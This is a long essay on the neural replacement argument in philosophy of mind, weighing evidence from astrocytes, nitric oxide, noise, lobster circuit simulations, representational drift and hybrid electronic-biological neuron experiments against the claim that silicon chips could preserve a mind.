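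Neurons also produce weak electric fields, which reach nearby cells almost instantly. In 2011 Costas Anastassiou and colleagues applied fields to slices of rat cortex and recorded from the neurons. The fields changed the voltage at the cell body by less than half a millivolt, whereas a resting neuron typically needs a rise of ten millivolts or more to fire. But they shifted the timing of spikes in cells that were already firing, especially when the fields fluctuated fewer than eight times a second. It is less clear how much this matters in an awake animal, where each neuron receives thousands of other inputs. Since a field is the sum of contributions from many cells, the surgeon might replace many neurons before anyone could detect that their contributions were missing.

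Active neurons make nitric oxide, a gas that passes straight through cell membranes. Steinert, Robinson and colleagues (2011), in *Nitric Oxide Is an Activity-Dependent Regulator of Target Neuron Intrinsic Excitability*, studied its effects in the auditory brainstem and the hippocampus, a region important for memory. Synaptic activity, acting through nitric oxide, more than tripled the current through one family of potassium channels in the receiving neurons. This changed how those neurons combined their inputs, although the shape of their spikes changed only modestly. The gas spreads quickly, but such changes build up over minutes or longer. *Nitric Oxide Signaling in the Auditory Pathway* describes how the gas can also affect nearby neurons that are receiving no synaptic input, an influence that a wiring diagram of synapses would not show.

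### A rule that changes

Synapses can strengthen within minutes, and neurons grow new ones over hours and days. Neurons also compensate for long-term changes in input. If an experimenter blocks all firing in a dish of cortical neurons for two days, the synapses between them become stronger. Cao notes that glial cells contribute to this adjustment by releasing a growth factor.

She therefore counts changes inside a neuron as part of its output, because they affect how it will respond later. One reply is that plasticity doesn't matter for what a person perceives at a given instant. She says this may be roughly right for a few hundred milliseconds, though even then a neuron adapts to what it has just received. But that isn't enough for the surgeon's patient. If the chips could not change with use, the patient might talk normally on the day of the operation but be unable to remember the conversation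 a week later.

Chalmers's definition of functional organization can cover all this if the strength of each synapse counts as part of a component's state. The chip then has to track thousands of slowly changing synaptic strengths as well as whether the cell is firing.

### Astrocytes

Chalmers said that if glial cells turned out to matter, the surgeon would replace them too. Evidence that they matter has grown quickly, especially for astrocytes, star-shaped glial cells whose fine branches surround synapses.

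*Norepinephrine signals through astrocytes to modulate synapses* (Lefton et al., 2025) reports that norepinephrine, a chemical the brain releases when something important happens, changes how strongly neurons influence one another by acting on astrocytes rather than directly on neurons. When the researchers deleted norepinephrine's receptors from astrocytes alone, the synapses stopped responding to it. Silencing astrocytes in three different ways had the same result. A surgeon who replaced every neuron with a perfect copy, including its norepinephrine receptors, would therefore lose this effect unless the astrocytes stayed or something else did their work.

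Astrocytes can also change what an animal does. In one virtual-reality experiment, larval zebrafish swam but saw no sign that they were moving forward, and eventually gave up. The Transmitter's *Astrocytes sense neuromodulators to orchestrate neuronal activity and shape behavior* explains that norepinephrine rises during the futile swimming and acts through astrocyte-like cells to turn on neurons that suppress swimming. According to Neuroscience News' *Astrocytes Control Behavior Through Slow Brain Signaling*, the astrocytes release ATP, which breaks down into adenosine, and the adenosine acts on the neurons. The process takes seconds to minutes, far longer than transmission at a synapse.

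In mice, astrocytes in the amygdala, a region involved in fear, become active when the animal recalls a frightening event a day or more later. Disrupting this activity makes the memory less stable, according to The Transmitter's *Engrams in amygdala lean on astrocytes to solidify memories*. *The brain cells long called 'support' found to be critical* (Rajalakshmi, 2026), a university's account of another study, describes astrocytes as being as important as neurons in fear memory. Such experiments show that a memory depends on astrocytes, but they can't show which kind of cell matters more, since a mouse without working neurons would have no memories either.

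### Blood flow and waste clearance

When neurons in a region become more active, they and the astrocytes around them release substances that widen nearby blood vessels. Blood flow begins to rise within a second or two and peaks a few seconds later. The extra blood supplies the tissue, but Moore and Cao, in *The hemo-neural hypothesis* (2008), propose that changes in blood flow also help process information. There is some direct evidence that vessels influence neurons. In 2006 John Garthwaite and colleagues found that nitric oxide from blood vessels in the rat optic nerve changes the voltage of the nerve fibers. It is much less certain whether such influences carry information that the brain uses.

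Neural activity also helps move cerebrospinal fluid through the brain. This fluid surrounds the brain, seeps into the tissue and carries away waste. Alzforum's *Do Sleep Rhythms Create Ion Waves That Rinse the Brain?* describes a February 2024 *Nature* paper in which Li-Feng Jiang-Xie, Jonathan Kipnis and colleagues tested whether firing drives this flow. They made mice unconscious with ketamine, and the mice's neurons fired together in slow waves, between 0.5 and 4 a second. Each spike moves ions across the membrane, so firing in unison sends waves of ions through the fluid between cells. A probe in the hippocampus recorded the local electrical field as an indirect measure of these waves.

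The researchers then used a virus to add an engineered receptor to neurons in the hippocampus on one side of the brain. They could then quiet those neurons with a drug and use the other side as a comparison. A tracer in the cerebrospinal fluid entered the quieted side more slowly, both under ketamine and in natural sleep. To test clearance, they let the tracer spread for three hours before quieting the neurons. Four hours later, more of it remained on the quieted side. They also made neurons fire in step by shining red light through the skull once or eight times a second, and more tracer entered the brain at both rates.

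Comparing two sides of one brain is a good design because both sides have the same heartbeat, breathing and anesthetic. The results strongly suggest that firing helps to move fluid, but other things move it too. *Orchestrating brain fluid dynamics* (Ciampi, Govoni and colleagues, 2026) lists pulsing arteries, breathing, posture and exercise. Physiologists also disagree about whether sleep speeds up clearance. In 2024, Nicholas Franks and colleagues reported that dye left the brains of mice more slowly during sleep and anesthesia.

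It matters more for the replacement argument that Jiang-Xie and colleagues measured how a tracer moved, not how a change in clearance affects thought. A silicon chip would not produce waves of ions, so a half-replaced brain might need a pump to keep its remaining neurons healthy. The pump would be unnecessary once all the cells were gone, because no tissue would be left to clean.

### Cao's argument

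In 1967, Hilary Putnam thought it "overwhelmingly probable" that creatures with very different physical make-up could share psychological states. Cao treats this as an empirical conjecture and argues that forty years of neuroscience have made it less likely.

Cao starts from the claim that a function limits what can perform it. Philosophers who defend multiple realizability usually choose examples with one clear purpose, like Searle's carburetor, which can be brass or steel. Each added requirement rules out some materials, and a part that does several jobs has to meet the requirements of all of them. Cao suggests that these limits could extend even to the brain's color. Being grayish-pink isn't one of the brain's functions, but there may be no set of green materials that could do everything the brain does. In that case, the laws of nature would rule out a green functional duplicate, even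 though being green wouldn't itself stop a brain from working.

Cao argues that the brain's parts do many jobs at once, and that its signaling is inseparable from its metabolism. For example, neurons run on ATP and also respond to it as a signal. ATP breaks down into adenosine, another signal. *Adenosine Signaling as a Central Integrative Network in Cellular Stress Responses* explains that adenosine reflects how much energy active neurons have been using and reduces their release of neurotransmitter. *Emerging roles of astrocytes in hippocampal circuitry and behavior* reports that while the hippocampus forms memories, astrocytes respond to norepinephrine by supplying neurons with lactate, a fuel.

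An engineer would probably have kept the power supply separate from the signals. As the brain evolved, existing molecules instead acquired new uses, and later processes came to depend on those uses. Cao calls this accumulation of dependencies "generative entrenchment," a term she borrows from the philosopher William Wimsatt. She concludes that very few other materials could meet the combined demands of the brain's functions.

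Cao argues that chips could not easily avoid the problem by calculating the chemistry instead of carrying it out, because simulating one interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond already takes an enormous amount of computation. Speed matters because many mental states depend on fast responses, so a replacement that took an hour to work out what to do about a falling vase would not have the same states.

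Cao reaches this conclusion as a functionalist. She calls herself a "chauvinistic functionalist" because she thinks the causal roles of mental states are so detailed that perhaps only something very like a brain could fill them. She says her argument is compatible with organizational invariance, because that principle leaves open whether silicon can have a brain's organization. Her doubts are about the whole collection of states that make up ordinary mental life. She is "agnostic, or even optimistic" about narrow abilities under restricted conditions, because far fewer of the brain's properties matter to them.

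ATP is so entrenched that nobody could remove it from a living brain and leave everything else as it was. But a replacement may not need one substance to do all of ATP's jobs. A chip could run on a battery and keep a running estimate of how much adenosine the original neuron would have produced. Deep inside a silicon region, it could pass this estimate to other chips as a number, and only chips next to living cells would have to release adenosine itself. The chip still could not ignore metabolism, because it would have to model the energy use of the neuron it replaced.

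After this reply, the dispute is about how many locations matter. Nitric oxide diffuses everywhere, so a replacement would have to detect it, or a simulated version of it, at what Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, calls "an infeasible number" of locations. But diffusion also evens out differences between neighboring points, so a much smaller number might be enough. Nobody yet knows how many locations a faithful replacement would need, or how many other processes are like this one.

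### Has anyone found a mind made differently?

Philosophers had doubted multiple realizability long before Cao. In 1999 William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued that its defenders compare brains in more detail than they compare minds. They say that humans and octopuses both feel pain, then list detailed differences between their nervous systems. But the nervous systems also have a good deal in common when compared as broadly as the pains are, and the pains probably differ when compared in as much detail as the nervous systems.

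Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro, whom Seth quotes, set a stricter test. They require cases where "relevantly the same function is performed in relevantly different ways". The rewired ferrets show how hard this test is to meet. They saw with auditory cortex, but less sharply than normal, so the function was not quite the same. The tissue had also come to resemble visual cortex, which made the structure less different.

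*Neuroscience and the Multiple Realization of Cognitive Functions* argues that neuroscientists have their own biological concept of multiple realization, which they use where they don't expect each function to match a single structure. A well-known case is a small circuit in crabs and lobsters that produces a rhythm controlling part of the stomach. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated about 20 million versions of this circuit with different ion channels and synapses. Hundreds of thousands produced a rhythm within the range found in living animals, often with very different settings. A large amount of one channel could make up for a small amount of another.

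The stomach circuit is good evidence that neurons with different properties can do the same work, which weakens the idea that every detail of a neuron matters. It is much weaker evidence that silicon could do that work, since every version of the circuit was a model of ions crossing membranes.

### Seth on programs and hardware

The neuroscientist Anil Seth also doubts that silicon could replace neurons, because he thinks brains lack the division between software and hardware that computers have. A program gives the same result on different machines because engineers design computers to keep the two separate, which constantly takes energy to correct errors. Seth finds no sharp line between "mindware" and "wetware" in a brain, and writes that for brains it is hard and perhaps impossible "to separate what they do from what they are". Activity alters the synapses it passes through, chemicals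 alter the activity, and each neuron has to keep itself alive while it signals.

One of Seth's examples comes from Chaitanya Chintaluri and Tim Vogels (2023), who argued that some spikes protect a neuron from harmful by-products that build up when it uses too little energy. If so, a neuron fires partly to maintain itself, even though the cells that receive those spikes respond to them as they would to any others. Seth presents this as a finding, but Chintaluri and Vogels based their case on computer models, so it is better to treat it as a plausible hypothesis.

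He also gives the example of Adrian Thompson, who used artificial evolution in the 1990s to configure computer chips for various tasks. Some of the resulting circuits depended on how far their components were from the power supply. Others worked only at certain room temperatures, so Thompson tried evolving them in fridges set at different temperatures. The chips were ordinary silicon, but nobody could have copied what they did by reading off a program.

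Seth says that such arguments refute the assumption that a silicon mind must be possible, but don't show that one is impossible. They count most against the idea of extracting a program from a brain and running it on a computer. The surgeon in the replacement argument instead replaces parts where they are, as an engineer might replace a component in one of Thompson's circuits. The engineer would succeed after learning that the component's distance from the power supply mattered. Likewise, the lack of a line between program and hardware makes it harder to know what to copy, but it doesn't show that copying is impossible.

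### What would show that an effect can be left out?

A defender of the replacement argument can reply to this list that something can affect other cells without contributing to the mind. The heart affects every neuron in the brain, and if it stops, a person loses consciousness within seconds. Yet patients with artificial hearts go on thinking and feeling, and hardly anyone would say that their old hearts were part of their minds. Perhaps blood flow, waste clearance and some of the work of astrocytes are also necessary for the mind without being part of it.

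Under this reply, the surgeon can deal with those effects differently but still has to deal with them, just as an artificial heart still has to pump. A pump or a drip is enough if neurons need only a steady supply of something, but if they respond to changes in the supply, the replacement has to reproduce those changes too.

An experiment could distinguish these cases. Seth describes a property called causal closure, which a large-scale description of a system has if intervening on finer details adds nothing to what one can determine at the large scale. Let F be the pattern of firing in a region, and let E be some other effect of neurons, such as the local level of nitric oxide. E can be left out of a description of firing if, for every pattern f and every level e within the normal range,

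P(later F | set F to f and E to e) = P(later F | set F to f).

A brain passes this test if, once experimenters have fixed its firing, changing the nitric oxide makes no difference to the firing that follows. The test has to cover the following minutes or days, because several of these effects are slow. Engineers build conventional computers to pass a similar test, so that small variations in voltage don't affect the program. Seth warns against assuming that brains would pass it.

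Versions of this test have already shown that some of the effects matter. Deleting the norepinephrine receptors from astrocytes changed how synapses responded, so a replacement brain needs something that does what those receptors do. Electric fields changed the timing of spikes in slices of cortex, though a test in a behaving animal would be more informative. The right experiment for waste clearance would suppress the slow waves in one region while a pump moved fluid through it at the normal rate. If neighboring regions then fired as usual for days, chips would not need to reproduce the ion waves.

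A replacement is unlikely to copy any of a neuron's effects perfectly, so someone has to decide how large a difference to tolerate. Peter Godfrey-Smith thinks likeness between a brain and its replacement comes in degrees. One reasonable standard is to tolerate differences no larger than the variation in a neuron's responses when it receives the same input twice.

The test also assumes that the surgeon has to preserve only firing. Someone who thinks the chemistry of living cells contributes to experience directly, rather than through firing, would have no reason to change their mind, whatever the result.

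## Can a part that behaves differently from a neuron keep the same process going?

According to the difference objection, a part that behaves differently from a neuron in some respect cannot preserve the process on which the mind depends. This claim is the objection's third premise and its weak point.

If any difference in a neuron's behavior were enough to end the process, living neurons couldn't keep it going either. A neuron that receives the same input twice fires at slightly different moments, so the process would end many times a second even if no neuron were replaced. An objector therefore has to say that some differences are too large, or that small ones add up.

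### Likeness by degrees

Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, argues that the differences between neurons and their replacements add up. He thinks the idea of a perfect functional duplicate, a system made of other materials that does exactly what a brain does, doesn't really make sense. We can describe what a part does coarsely or finely, and no two parts do quite the same thing when we describe them in enough detail.

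Godfrey-Smith's simplest example is timing. Functionalists have traditionally described a mind by listing its states and what each leads to, which leaves out how long anything takes. Chalmers's definition of functional organization also leaves this out, since it gives each component's state at the next step without fixing how long a step lasts. This hardly matters for a word processor, because a slow computer and a fast one can run the same program. Some facts about timing clearly matter in a brain, such as which signals arrive together, but it is hard to say which others do. If a chip takes a millisecond longer than the neuron it replaced, is the new brain still a perfect duplicate? Godfrey-Smith calls the question "ill-posed" and says that the two brains are simply similar to some degree.

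Chalmers wrote in a later book, *Reality+*, that a perfect simulation of a brain would include any physical process that makes a difference to how the brain functions. Godfrey-Smith answers that an extra millisecond does make a difference, though a tiny one. He expects such differences to accumulate as the surgeon replaces more neurons. The patient's behavior would then change slightly, for instance in its timing and in how precisely the patient repeats a movement. Good instruments could detect these changes even if the patient noticed nothing. He therefore concludes that we have no reason to believe a slow replacement would leave experience unaffected.

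This conclusion is more modest than the difference objection. Godfrey-Smith grants that, as far as his argument shows, a computer of present-day design might reproduce everything that matters much. He denies only that the replacement argument gives us a reason to think so.

How far small differences accumulate depends on how a circuit combines them. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a signal passes through ten neurons in a row and then reaches a group of cells with a rhythm of 40 cycles a second, so that each cycle lasts 25 milliseconds. The surgeon replaces all ten neurons with chips that are each 1 millisecond late:

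total delay = 10 × 1 ms = 10 ms

shift within the cycle = (10 ms ÷ 25 ms) × 360° = 144°

A signal that used to arrive at the peak of the rhythm now arrives close to the trough. If the receiving cells respond only near the peak, they won't respond to it, even though each of the ten chips seemed fine when tested alone.

The figure of 144 degrees depends on every chip erring in the same direction and on nothing correcting the errors. If the chips were early as often as late, with independent errors that had a standard deviation of 1 millisecond, the total error would typically be about √10, or 3.2, milliseconds, which is 46 degrees. If each stage halved the error it received before adding a millisecond of its own, the total would stay below 2 milliseconds, or 29 degrees. A surgeon who knew the chips were late could also speed them up, since electronic circuits are usually much faster than neurons.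 Godfrey-Smith is right that differences can accumulate, but whether they do depends on the particular circuit.

### Defining the problem away

A defender of the replacement argument can answer that a late chip is not the part the argument describes. Papaioannou (2009), in *Wernicke's aphasia and the CRA*, made this point on an online discussion list. Another participant had cited a magazine article about quail and chicken neurons as evidence that one neuron can't simply replace another. In experiments of this kind, biologists have transplanted brain tissue from quail embryos into chick embryos, and some of the chicks later crowed like quail. Papaioannou replied that in that case quail neurons aren't functionally equivalent to chicken neurons, and that the argument concerns only replacements that are. He added that one person's neurons might not be equivalent to another's, and that an adequate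 model of a brain might have to extend to the level of molecules.

Chalmers defends organizational invariance in the same way. He writes that the principle "does not even come into play" if the silicon doesn't duplicate the brain's organization.

This reply makes the replacement argument less appealing, however, because much of its appeal comes from the thought that a surgeon could in principle carry out the operation. If no chip could meet the definition, the operation would be impossible. In *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, Pober and Schwitzgebel think that the laws of nature probably don't allow a silicon chip to preserve all of a neuron's relevant functions, and that matching a neuron that closely "probably requires another biological neuron". They still believe that consciousness can arise in very different materials, but they argue for this from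 the variety of life that probably exists elsewhere in the universe. They add that even if human consciousness needs something like neurons, other kinds of consciousness might not.

Chalmers considers the worry that neural replacement is impossible in practice, perhaps because a chip wouldn't fit in the available space. He doubts that such a technical fact would matter. Gradual replacement must be possible between *some* pairs of systems, he says, and it would be arbitrary to accept organizational invariance for those and reject it for the rest. This is a good answer to someone who accepts that a duplicate could exist but thinks surgeons could never install it piece by piece. It doesn't help if the laws of nature rule out a silicon duplicate altogether, because organizational invariance would then imply nothing about silicon.

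*The Limits of Artificial Consciousness*, an essay written for a university philosophy course, argues that if only biological brains can have a brain's organization, the principle implies merely that two creatures with identically structured brains in identical states have identical experiences. Any physicalist already believes that, so the essay calls the principle trivial and rejects it. But a trivial principle can still be true, and this one wouldn't be entirely trivial, since two living brains could have the same organization but different molecules. Someone who ties experience to particular molecules would have to deny that these brains have the same experiences.

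A defender can avoid most of the problem by giving up exact duplication. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, states functionalism in two parts: systems with identical functional organization have identical mental properties, and systems with similar organization have correspondingly similar ones. The second part implies that if imperfect chips make the patient's brain work slightly differently, the patient should still have a mind, though a slightly different one.

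Drugs already produce changes of this sort. Caffeine blocks adenosine receptors across much of the brain, which changes how many neurons behave at once. People who drink coffee feel more alert, but their minds clearly survive. The graded version of functionalism can easily accommodate this, but it has to assume that small differences in organization never make a large difference to the mind. It also needs a way to measure similarity, because without one the surgeon can learn very little from the phrase "correspondingly similar".

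### Staying within the noise

In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers offers another reply, which doesn't depend on perfect copies. He is answering people who think that brains vary continuously while computers work in discrete steps. In some systems a tiny rounding error grows until the whole system behaves differently, and critics feared that any computer simulation of a brain would go wrong in this way.

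He replies that for duplicating our cognitive capacities, "a close approximation is as good as the real thing." Random noise limits the precision of every quantity in a neuron, so no mental ability can depend on differences smaller than the noise. If noise swamped everything beyond the tenth decimal place, a simulation accurate to the twentieth would do as well as the brain reliably can. It might still act differently from the original on a given occasion, but only in ways the original could have acted if its noise had been slightly different. The simulation could even include an approximation of the noise.

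The same reasoning suggests how accurate a chip has to be. Imagine a neuron that receives the same input many times and fires at moments that vary with a standard deviation of 5 milliseconds. The chip that replaces it has the same spread but is 0.1 milliseconds late on average. As another illustration, we can work out how many spikes an experimenter would have to record from each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, using the usual 5 percent threshold for significance:

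n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (5 ÷ 0.1)² ≈ 39,000

The experimenter would need roughly 40,000 spikes from the neuron and as many from the chip, assuming that the errors are independent from spike to spike and follow a bell curve. At five spikes a second, that would take more than two hours of recording from each.

A delay that is hard to detect could still do harm. A thousand chips with the same delay would together produce 40,000 spikes in about eight seconds. A cell that averaged their signals would also average out most of the random variation, leaving a spread of about 5 ÷ √1,000, or 0.16 milliseconds. That is not much larger than the delay, so the variation would no longer hide it. Even then, the delay might do no damage, since signals that are all equally late stay synchronized.

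A chip could keep every spike within the neuron's normal range of timing and still be a poor copy, for example by always firing at the late edge of that range. A good chip must also match how often the neuron fires early or late, and how its timing errors correlate with those of other cells. Chalmers's stricter proposal, to approximate the noise process, could cover both.

Godfrey-Smith objects that the reply considers only one operation at a time. Neurons are changed by their own activity, so a neuron follows a different rule today than it did yesterday. A small difference in when a chip fires can change the strength of a synapse, which changes what the next cell does and, in turn, other synapses. These effects compound over months. He therefore rejects noise as a reason to "lower the bar" and counts it as another functional difference between living and artificial systems.

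So the surgeon has to copy how the neuron changes as well as how it fires. It is less clear that compounding differences count against a chip that does both. Two living copies of the same brain would also diverge, because noise would strengthen a synapse in one and not in the other. Godfrey-Smith himself points out that calling a patient "unchanged" after a slow replacement means comparing two histories, one with the operation and one without. But noise makes many histories possible without the operation, so the history with the chips should be compared with that whole range.

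If the chips lead the patient's brain to a state it might have reached without them, compounding differences are no special reason to distrust the chips. If they consistently push the brain outside the range of such states, say by making it learn too slowly, the objector has found a difference that matters. Nobody can run this comparison on a whole human brain, but neuroscientists know something about how much difference smaller circuits can tolerate.

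### Twenty million lobster circuits

In the lobster's stomach circuit, three types of neuron fire in bursts, always in the same order. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated this circuit using a simplified model with one neuron of each type. They used five versions of the first neuron, five of the second and six of the third. Each of the seven synapses had five or six possible strengths, ranging from zero to strong enough to nearly fix the receiving cell's voltage. They simulated all 20,250,000 combinations.

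About 4 million of the model circuits, or 20 percent, produced bursts in the right order. For a stricter test, the researchers measured 15 features of the rhythm in 99 lobsters, such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts. In 452,516 of the model circuits, or 2.2 percent, all 15 features were within the normal range. These circuits included every possible combination of the three neurons. Two circuits could produce almost the same pattern even though every setting the researchers compared differed by at least a factor of three.

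The normal range is wide, with cycles lasting from about 0.95 to 2.07 seconds, so the result might only reflect a loose standard for "the same rhythm". To check this, the researchers chose three of the successful circuits and, for each one, found all the others that differed from it by less than 10 percent on every feature. Within the resulting groups of 534, 633 and 207 circuits, most of the synapses still varied over their full range.

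The exception was the synapse from the second neuron to the third, which was almost always weak in the circuits that worked and is also weak in living animals. So this circuit tolerates large differences in most of its synapses but very little difference in this one. It would have been hard to identify that synapse from a list of the circuit's parts alone.

The findings are only partly encouraging for the surgeon, because a chip that differs much from the original neuron may not work unless the surgeon also adjusts the neuron's neighbors. Almost 98 percent of the simulated circuits failed the stricter test, and those that passed did so because their settings suited one another. A neuron from one working circuit might ruin the rhythm of another, so two whole circuits can be equivalent even though their parts aren't interchangeable. The replacement argument, however, has the surgeon swap parts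 one at a time. Prinz and colleagues add that living circuits have to produce several patterns in response to different chemicals, which could narrow the range of workable settings.

Later work also suggests that some properties need to be copied more carefully than others. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* describes 100 model circuits that had similar rhythms but different settings. Changes to the synapses disrupted these circuits less than changes to the neurons' own electrical properties did.

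All of these circuits were models. Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether a database of simulations is the right way to find out how much living circuits vary. Grashow, Brookings and Marder (2010), in *Compensation for Variable Intrinsic Neuronal Excitability by Circuit-Synaptic Interactions*, tested experimentally whether circuits with different underlying properties can produce similar activity. They found that synapses can make up for differences in how excitable neurons are.

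According to *Temperature compensation in a small rhythmic circuit*, warming the stomach circuit of living crabs by 15°C makes its rhythm two to three times faster, but its neurons still fire in the same order and at the same points in the cycle. The circuit therefore tolerates changes in absolute timing far larger than a few milliseconds, as long as the relative timing of its neurons stays the same.

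If the crab's neurons doubled their speed on a warm day, a chip with constant timing would fall out of step, even though it was behaving exactly as it had when the surgeon tested it. To stay in step, it would have to respond to temperature roughly as the neurons do. This is difficult to arrange even in a model. The researchers had to find 31 settings for the strengths of the channels and synapses, and 24 more for how temperature affects them, and they report that a random search would almost never succeed.

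### Cells that change while behavior stays the same

In mammals, the responses of many neurons change over weeks even when the animal is doing the same thing. Neuroscientists call this representational drift.

In *Dynamic Reorganization of Neuronal Activity Patterns in Parietal Cortex*, Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017) trained mice to run through a T-shaped maze in virtual reality. White walls at the start meant the mouse should turn left at the end, and black walls meant right. The mice needed their parietal cortex for this task. When the researchers suppressed activity there in a separate group, correct choices fell from about 85 percent to just above chance.

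The team followed individual neurons in this region for a month. On a typical day, the activity of about 29 percent of the active neurons indicated whether the mouse was on a left-turn or right-turn trial. But the informative neurons kept changing, and only about 2 percent were informative on every day that the researchers could identify them. After a few weeks, knowing which neurons had been informative at the start was little better than guessing. Meanwhile, the mice kept choosing correctly at a mostly steady rate.

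Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues (2020), in *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex*, found similar changes in a region that many researchers thought was responsible for identifying smells. They recorded 379 neurons in six mice over 32 days, and only 2.8 percent responded stably to the test odors. They also trained a simple classifier to identify odors from the neurons' activity in the first 200 milliseconds after a sniff. It was right 74 percent of the time on the first day but only 33 percent on the last, compared with 25 percent for guessing. In another experiment, mice learned to flee from an odor that had been paired with a shock. They kept fleeing from it even though the neurons' responses to it drifted about as fast as their responses to other odors.

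One explanation, discussed in *Stable task information from an unstable neural population*, is that the brain has more neurons than it needs for the task, so their changes can cancel out. Suppose the next region responds to a weighted sum of many cells' firing rates, w₁r₁ + … + wₙrₙ. A set of changes Δr₁, …, Δrₙ will have no effect on it if

w₁Δr₁ + … + wₙΔrₙ = 0.

For example, if two cells have equal weights, one can fire five fewer spikes if the other fires five more. This may explain part of what Driscoll and colleagues saw, since a fixed way of reading the whole population kept working for more than a week. It explains the smell experiment less well, because Schoonover and colleagues found that the similarities between responses to different odors changed too.

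Drift varies widely between brain regions. *Differential stability of task variable representations in retrosplenial cortex* notes that responses to learned movements and to simple visual features, such as the angle of a line, stay stable for days or weeks. Researchers disagree about what causes drift. *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* traces some of it to changes in how animals take in a scene. In *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex*, researchers recorded the position, speed and force of mice moving through a maze and concluded that changes in behavior did not explain the drift they measured.

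These experiments are better evidence against the objection's third premise than the constant turnover of molecules in a neuron, because a neuron can keep doing the same job while its molecules change, but in drift the job itself changes. A cell that helped signal a left turn in the first week may have nothing to do with turning by the fourth. If any difference in behavior were enough to end the process on which a mouse's mind depends, the mouse would lose that process within a month, even if none of its neurons were replaced.

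An objector could reply that drift is part of the process, just as a river's changing course is part of the river. That may be right, but the objector must then give up the claim that *every* difference matters and find some way to tell changes that belong to the process from changes that interrupt it.

Drift gives only limited support to the idea that a chip could behave differently from the neuron it replaces and still keep the same process going. Neurons usually drift over days or weeks, which gives other cells time to change with them, whereas a chip differs as soon as the surgeon installs it. Also, a mouse that keeps turning the right way shows only that it can still do the task.

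Drift also supports Godfrey-Smith's claim that neurons change with use. *Sensory experience steers representational drift in mouse visual cortex* reports one example. In the smell experiments, responses to odors that the mice smelled every day drifted less than half as fast as responses to unfamiliar ones, and the drift sped up again once the daily exposure stopped.

### The premise that both sides need

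The difference objection is valid as it stands, but only because its third premise is so strong. A version with a believable premise would go like this:

1. The mind depends on a process in the brain, and that process requires each neuron to do certain things within certain limits.
2. Every artificial part goes outside at least one of those limits.
3. So no artificial part preserves the process.

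The fact that chips always differ from neurons doesn't establish the new second premise, because it's possible that none of the differences matter. Showing that every chip so far has fallen short isn't enough either, because each may have fallen short in a different way that engineers could fix. The objector needs to identify a requirement, or a combination of requirements, that no artificial part could meet. Cao attempts this by arguing that few materials could meet all of the brain's requirements at once.

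Godfrey-Smith thinks it matters whether a replacement part affects the brain's large-scale electrical rhythms as a neuron does, because he suspects that experience depends on these rhythms as well as on signals between individual neurons. Part of his evidence comes from an experiment in which Martyna Grabowska and colleagues showed flies two objects that flickered at different rates. Flies normally pay more attention to the larger object. When the researchers activated a reward circuit in the flies' brains to associate the smaller object with reward, the flies became more likely to attend to it, and a fast rhythm in their brains became locked in time to its flicker.

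If attention depends on this kind of locking, a chip that added a constant delay of a few milliseconds could still work, because the delay would shift the rhythm relative to the flicker but leave the two locked together. Delays that varied unpredictably from moment to moment could break the lock, even if they were shorter on average. Godfrey-Smith thinks an artificial system would need real large-scale rhythms of this kind, not just a model of them, but he allows that someone might be able to build such a system.

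A defender of the replacement argument needs the same list of limits. Saying that a chip has "the same function" as a neuron means saying that it stays within these limits, and nobody can check that without knowing what they are. Chalmers asks for a description fine enough to determine the patient's behavioral dispositions, but that leaves open how precisely we should describe the behavior. Suppose the patient answers every question 10 milliseconds later than before. A friend would say that the patient's dispositions haven't changed, while a psychologist with a timer would say that they have.

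Noise gives the defender a principled reason to side with the friend. People's reaction times vary by much more than 10 milliseconds from one attempt to the next, so nearly all the patient's slower answers would be ones they might have given before the operation. This normal variation is a reasonable limit on how much behavior can change, but someone who thinks that experience depends on finer details of the brain would have no reason to accept it as a limit for experience.

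## What has happened when artificial neurons were connected to living ones?

Since the early 1990s, physiologists and engineers have connected artificial neurons to living cells from lobsters, leeches and rodents and recorded how the living cells responded. Each team had to decide which of a neuron's effects to copy, and could tell from the living cells' responses whether copying those effects was enough. Surgeons have not replaced neurons in a person's brain with chips.

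### An electronic neuron in the lobster's stomach circuit

The best-known experiments used the lobster circuit whose simulated versions produced similar rhythms with very different settings. In the California spiny lobster, 14 neurons drive the muscles that move shredded food from the stomach to the digestive tract. *Oscillatory network spontaneously recovers both activity and robustness* describes how they are connected. The anterior burster (AB) neuron sets the pace together with two pyloric dilator (PD) neurons, which are connected to it by gap junctions. The other neurons, including the lateral pyloric (LP) neuron, follow. All the chemical synapses inhibit the receiving cell, so the groups take turns firing.

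Taken out of the circuit, these cells lose their regularity. Abarbanel (2000), in *Small Networks of Biological and Electronic Neurons*, describes them as chaotic oscillators that produce a steady rhythm only by working together. Abarbanel's team in San Diego found that an isolated cell's voltage behaved as if only three to five variables governed it, so they built an electronic neuron with three:

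dx/dt = ay + bx² − cx³ − dz + I

dy/dt = e − fx² − y

dz/dt = μ(S(x + h) − z)

Here x is the voltage, y a fast current and z a slow one. I is a steady current that the experimenter supplies, and the other letters are constants. Because μ is very small, z changes slowly. While the neuron fires, z builds up and pushes the voltage down until firing stops. Then z drains away and firing starts again, which produces the bursts seen in the living cells. The university's announcement of the work (UCSD, 1999) gives the cost of the parts as $7.50 and quotes Rob Elson, one of the researchers, as saying that they had replaced a neuron "without getting lost in the details".

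The team reported the main experiment in Szucs, Varona and colleagues (2000), *Interacting biological and electronic neurons generate realistic oscillatory rhythms*. They replaced the AB neuron with the device. Abarbanel and Selverston (2000), in *Physics and Medicine*, say that without that neuron the remaining living neurons oscillated so irregularly that the muscles could not have used their signals. Once the device and the living cells could affect each other, the normal rhythm returned. "We've created lobster 'epilepsy' and then cured it," Abarbanel said in the announcement.

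The device replaced the AB neuron in its interaction with an isolated pair of PD neurons, according to *Synchronous Behavior of Two Coupled Electronic Neurons*, a companion paper from the same laboratory by Pinto, Varona and colleagues. The announcement gives the impression of a larger experiment, in which the device joined a working group of 14 neurons.

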